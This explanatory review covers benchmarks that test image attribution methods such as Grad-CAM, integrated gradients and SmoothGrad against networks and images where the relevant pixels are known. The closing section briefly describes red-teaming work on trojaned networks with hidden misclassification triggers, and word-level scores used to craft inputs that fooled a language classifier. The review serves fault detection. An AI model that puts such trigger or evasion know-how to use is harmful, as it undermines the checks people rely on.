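Suppose a saliency map for a hip X-ray highlights the edge of the picture instead of the bone. The method may be wrong, or the network may really use the edge. The second explanation is plausible because networks often learn such shortcuts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a network that relied on the type of scanner to detect hip fractures. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to know which parts of the image the network uses. They can arrange this by building a network that has no access to part of the image, or images in which only one part predicts the class.

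### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built an ImageNet classifier that ignores the bottom quarter of its input. They removed the last max pooling step from VGG-16, so the first layer after the convolutions receives the full 14 by 14 grid. They then permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of this grid to that layer. They summarised the work in an extended abstract of the same title at IJCAI 2025.

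Each position in the top five rows depends on a large window of pixels, so these rows still respond to more than the top of the photograph. But none of these windows reaches the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, so this strip, 24% of the image, can't affect any logit. The network remained realistic, ranking the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network with no weights set to zero.

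The researchers made 100 images by joining the top of one animal photograph to the bottom of another of the same class. They generated 100 more with an image model, each showing one animal stacked on another. In both sets, one animal is visible to the network and the other is mostly in the unseen strip. They scored each map by dividing the Euclidean norm of its values in the strip by the norm of the whole map. A correct map scores 0 and a uniform map about 0.49.

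On the joined photographs, Grad-CAM averaged 0.227. Six related methods scored between 0.199 and 0.517, and only HiResCAM scored 0. The results for the generated images were similar. Because the measure squares the attributions, a score of 0.227 means that about 5% of the sum of squares lies in the strip, not that 22.7% of the attribution does. Grad-CAM therefore puts much less there than a uniform map would, but anything above 0 is an error.

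The error comes from averaging each channel's gradient over all positions. A disconnected position has a derivative of zero, but Grad-CAM multiplies its activation by the channel's average derivative, which is usually not zero. HiResCAM skips the averaging, so it gives such positions a score of zero. Randomizing the model's weights would not expose this error, since Grad-CAM's map depends on them.

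Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, followed by a ReLU, max pooling and a single weighted sum. The weights from the bottom half of the pooled grid are zero. The filters and the remaining weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position is at least

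((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/(16π)) × (τ²/(hw)) × ‖m‖

The grid has h by w positions before pooling and h′ by w′ after it. The last factor, ‖m‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the patch that a grid position responds to. The bound is positive wherever this patch isn't completely black. The formula is the same for both halves of the image.

This is because each channel's weight in Grad-CAM is an average of random numbers from the top half. The weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the activations are, so the weighted sum at each position is distributed symmetrically around zero. Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes the negative sums, which makes the expected score positive. Without the ReLU, the expected score would be zero everywhere. The theorem therefore shows only that Grad-CAM doesn't separate unseen regions from seen ones in this network, not that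 it favors unseen regions. It also applies only before training, so the trained VGG-16 provides better evidence for practical use.

HiResCAM's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. Its map is zero in all nine disconnected rows, so enlarging it to the size of the photograph leaves the bottom 61% blank, even though the network can see more than half of that area. Integrated gradients on pixels would give zero to every pixel in the unseen strip, because the derivative there is zero all along the path, and could still give scores to the other pixels.

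### Grids of photographs

Many studies compare maps with boxes drawn around objects, which assumes that the network uses nothing outside the box. The grid pointing game is designed to avoid this assumption. It uses a two-by-two grid of photographs from four different classes and measures the share of the positive attribution for each class that falls on the matching photograph. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25.

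Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that this game can still penalise a correct map. In one of their grids, which contained two breeds of dog, covering parts of one dog affected the logit for the other breed, so a map that highlighted both dogs could be right.

A stricter version, called DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives it its own output, so the other three photographs can't affect that output. Two photographs of the same class are in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class. Each version of the test used 2,000 maps per method, computed with VGG-11 and ResNet-18 and only from photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

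The gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, were nearly perfect on DiFull. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, although only one could affect the output. This is the same averaging error as in the masked network. The success of the gradient-based methods is real but easy to achieve, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. Any method that multiplies by the gradient therefore passes, however badly it distributes attribution within the right photograph. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check the attribution within that photograph.

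In the ordinary grid game, gradient-based maps of pixels did poorly, with positive scores almost as common outside the correct photograph as inside it. But when the researchers applied integrated gradients and gradient times input to the last convolutional layer, both methods located the photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's usual advantage thus comes from the layer it is applied to, because it has to explain only the last part of the network, where the activations already represent objects.

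Blurring improved the maps considerably. After a blur with a 257-pixel window, integrated gradients for pixels did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer of VGG-11, on grids 448 pixels wide. The two methods also agreed more on which images were easy, with the rank correlation between their localization scores rising from 0.34 to 0.80.

Blurring probably helps because neighbouring pixels often have large scores of opposite sign. Their sum can estimate a region's contribution well even when the individual scores are mostly noise. But a blur this wide removes detail, so the blurred map can show which photograph mattered but not which part of it. For gradient times input, blurring helped on VGG-11 but not on ResNet-18 or a VGG-11 with batch normalization, a step that recentres the activations. The researchers suspect that this recentring effectively randomizes the signs of the contributions.

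### Digits that can appear in two places

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, designed the images, rather than the network, so that the relevant part is known. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

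Ordinary networks were 99.99% accurate on these images, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the square. So did maps from integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion, which covers patches of the image and measures the change in output. When the researchers trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, nearly all the maps highlighted only the digit. They conclude that a map for one image can highlight places where the digit appears in other images, and call this feature leakage.

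The theorem uses a simplified dataset. Each input has d blocks, and the signal that determines the label appears in one of the first d/2, chosen at random. All the other blocks contain only weak noise. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large in each of the first d/2 blocks and zero in the rest. The gradient therefore excludes the blocks that never contain the signal, but it doesn't show which block contains the signal in a given input.

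Gradients can also show leakage in a linear model. Let the input be ten numbers, of which one of the first five is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. The function f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ always has the right sign, and its gradient is 1 for each of the first five inputs, including the four that are 0. This correctly measures sensitivity, since changing any of the five would change the output. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the whole score to the one active input, so it has no leakage here. It did leak in BlockMNIST, because the square isn't blank and its pixels can receive scores.

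On BlockMNIST, blanking out the square left the predictions unchanged, but it may have changed the logits, which the maps explain. Some attribution to the square could therefore be correct.

After adversarial training, all the methods except LRP highlighted only the digit. This is one of the clearest positive results for gradient maps, although it applies only to the retrained networks.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

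Adebayo and colleagues asked whether attribution maps can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't know about. They added either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs.

They confirmed the shortcut by adding the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network then assigned more than 85% of these images to the chosen class, they counted it as relying on the signal. For a network to count as normal, this figure had to stay below 10% for every signal and class. The check doesn't use an attribution method, so its result is independent of the maps it is compared with.

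The ideal map for a network that relies on the tag highlights only the tag. The researchers compared real maps with this ideal using SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity measure from the randomization tests. These are the results for integrated gradients on images with a tag:

| Network | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Doesn't rely on the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

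The maps highlight a tag that the network uses, but on the dog photographs they highlight it almost as much when the network doesn't use it, so a user would learn very little from seeing the tag highlighted. Guided backpropagation matched the ideal map best when the network relied on the tag (0.81 on hand X-rays), but it also scored highest of the four methods on those X-rays when the network didn't (0.61). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

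A user who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. For such images, the researchers compared the maps of networks that had learned the shortcut with those of normal networks, and concluded that the maps would not warn the user. The results support this less directly than the conclusion suggests, because the integrated gradients maps for hand X-rays did differ, with a similarity of 0.35, which the researchers class as weak. But this difference is of little use to someone who has no second network to compare.

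The user study is more direct. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about possible shortcuts and others did not. The table gives the median ratings for a network that relied on one:

| Explanation shown | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
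| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which tests for concepts the user names | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad, the only attribution method in the user study, made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network, even when they knew what might be wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

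Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attribution maps to confirm a suspicion that a network relies on a visible signal. The user chooses images that contain the signal and computes the map for the class associated with it. Since a tag can also be bright in a normal network's map, it seems wise to add the tag to other images and see whether the prediction changes.

### Deletion scores and localization scores

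Most comparisons of attribution methods use ordinary networks, for which nobody knows the right answer. They rely on two kinds of measure:

- **Deletion** removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and averages the network's confidence in the class along the way. Lower is better. Insertion adds the pixels to an empty image in the same order, and higher is better.
- **Localization** compares the map with a mask of the object. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the mask. Overlap divides the area that the map and the mask share by the total area that either covers.

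Deletion measures how the network's output changes when pixels are removed, while localization measures agreement with a person's idea of what should matter. The two can rank maps differently. For example, an object covers four pixels, and the logit is the sum of one of these pixels and one background pixel, each with the value 1. Map A highlights the two pixels that the network uses, and map B highlights the whole object. Deleting A's pixels lowers the logit from 2 to 0, while deleting B's lowers it only to 1, so A scores better on deletion. But A's overlap with the object (intersection over union) is 1/5 and B's is 1, so B scores better on localization even though it is the incorrect map.

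The measures can also disagree for less informative reasons. Deletion uses only the ranking of the pixels, and it produces images unlike the network's training data. Shah and colleagues got inconsistent results across architectures until they trained new networks on the altered images. They trained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only the pixels with the smallest, then compared the two networks' accuracy.

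For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest when the test kept less than about 40% of the image. The pixels with the largest gradients were more useful for adversarially trained networks. The test assumes that the new network learns the same features as the old one, and the researchers consider this its main limitation.

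### Average gradients compared with integrated gradients

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, compared several methods with both kinds of measure. AGOP stands for average gradient outer product, a table that contains, for every pair of pixels, the product of their derivatives averaged over the training images. Its diagonal gives the average squared derivative of each pixel. AGOP-Global uses the diagonal as a single map for all images. AGOP-Weighted multiplies the size of each derivative in the current image by

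√(the pixel's average squared derivative / the largest such average)

A pixel whose average is a quarter of the largest therefore has its score halved. This reduces the scores of pixels that rarely matter in the training data.

The first benchmark uses images of 8 by 8 pixels, in which a shape made of four pixels determines the class. The network has only 234 parameters. In one task the shape stays in the same place, and in another it moves and rotates:

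| Task and method | Highest pixel on the shape | Overlap with the shape | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed shape: random map | 0.093 | 0.059 | 0.560 |
| Fixed shape: Grad-CAM | 0.000 | 0.113 | 0.442 |
| Fixed shape: integrated gradients | 0.697 | 0.218 | 0.463 |
| Fixed shape: AGOP-Weighted | 0.642 | 0.314 | 0.457 |
| Moving shape: random map | 0.052 | 0.061 | 0.502 |
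| Moving shape: plain gradient | 0.774 | 0.225 | 0.455 |
| Moving shape: integrated gradients | 0.973 | 0.540 | 0.455 |
| Moving shape: AGOP-Weighted | 0.767 | 0.233 | 0.455 |

With the fixed shape, Grad-CAM has the best deletion score, but its highest-valued pixel is never on the shape. Katakam attributes this to the network's last grid, which has only 3 by 3 positions. With the moving shape, integrated gradients overlaps the shape more than twice as much as the plain gradient does, and its highest-valued pixel is almost always on the shape. This is among the strongest results for integrated gradients on images with a known answer, but the deletion scores of the last three methods are identical.

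Integrated gradients did badly in a third task, where the shape modifies a random background by multiplication. Its overlap was 0.048, below the 0.060 of a random map, while AGOP-Global reached 0.337. But AGOP-Global can't explain individual predictions, because it gives every image the same map, and its overlap fell to 0.080 when the shape moved.

The second benchmark uses rendered scenes and a ResNet-18 that decides whether most of the objects are metal or rubber. Katakam reports that AGOP-Weighted and AGOP-Global beat integrated gradients in overlap by 18% and 37%. However, integrated gradients scored 0.109, below the 0.130 of a random map. AGOP-Weighted scored 0.129, also slightly below the random map, so its 18% lead is not evidence of a good explanation. AGOP-Global reached 0.149, and SmoothGrad did best with 0.179. The deletion score of integrated gradients was 0.479, the same as that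 of the random map.

### Larger vision models

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether larger networks have better maps, as they might if they learn clearer concepts. They compared 11 ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers with 7 to 303 million parameters. They applied five explanation methods, including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, to pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays, all with masks of the relevant region.

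The largest model in a family scored best in 11 of 90 statistical tests of the effect of size. Smaller models matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the differences were small. Pretraining on other images didn't consistently help either. It improved the score in 15 of 60 tests, and the model without it did at least as well in another 15.

One of their measures takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as there are pixels in the mask, and reports the share that fall inside it. A random map would on average score the mask's share of the image, which makes the results easy to judge:

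| Images | Expected score of a random map | Integrated gradients, all models | Grad-CAM, all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.328–0.358 | 0.313–0.458 |
| COVID X-rays | 0.181 | 0.201–0.235 | 0.195–0.349 |
| X-rays of collapsed lungs | 0.014 | 0.018–0.032 | 0.009–0.024 |

Integrated gradients is only slightly better than chance for every model, so there was little quality for a larger model to improve. Most of the models classified the pets and the COVID X-rays almost perfectly, and Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may use evidence outside the masks. Noisy maps would produce the same scores. The masks can't distinguish between these explanations because they show what an annotator considered relevant, not what the network used.

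Their other measure averages the share of positive attribution inside the mask and the share of negative attribution outside it. Integrated gradients scored about 0.5 everywhere, as a random map with both signs would. But a map whose attribution is concentrated on the object can also score 0.5. If 90% of the positive attribution and 90% of the negative attribution lie inside the mask, the two shares are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. Because integrated gradients often gives neighbouring pixels opposite signs, this measure may miss information that the map contains.

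### Comparison with a blank map

Stephen Casper, who led the copy/paste attacks on ResNet-18, criticises attribution researchers for sometimes declaring a method better after looking at a few maps, or using a measure that has little to do with any task an engineer faces. He prefers tests on planted faults. In their 2023 work on red teaming, he and his colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a network with trojans, hidden triggers that make it misclassify any image containing them. They measured the average difference between each map and a mask of the trigger.

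Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion almost always did worse than a blank map. Occlusion is one of the oldest and simplest methods.

Casper concedes that a map can score worse than a blank one and still be informative. If the trigger covers 100 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, a blank map differs from the mask by 100 in total. A map that gives the trigger's pixels a score of 1 and every other pixel 0.01 differs by about 501, even though the trigger is easy to see in it. But he argues that a blank map is still easy to beat, since a map that highlights only one pixel of the trigger would do so.

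Attribution maps, like the activation atlas, can't reveal a trigger that isn't in any of the user's images. Casper adds that a user might learn as much by looking at which test images the network gets wrong, and he knew of no study comparing the two approaches. He credits attribution with one success in finding new faults, on text instead of images. Scores for individual words helped people write inputs that fooled a language classifier, though this took a lot of human effort.
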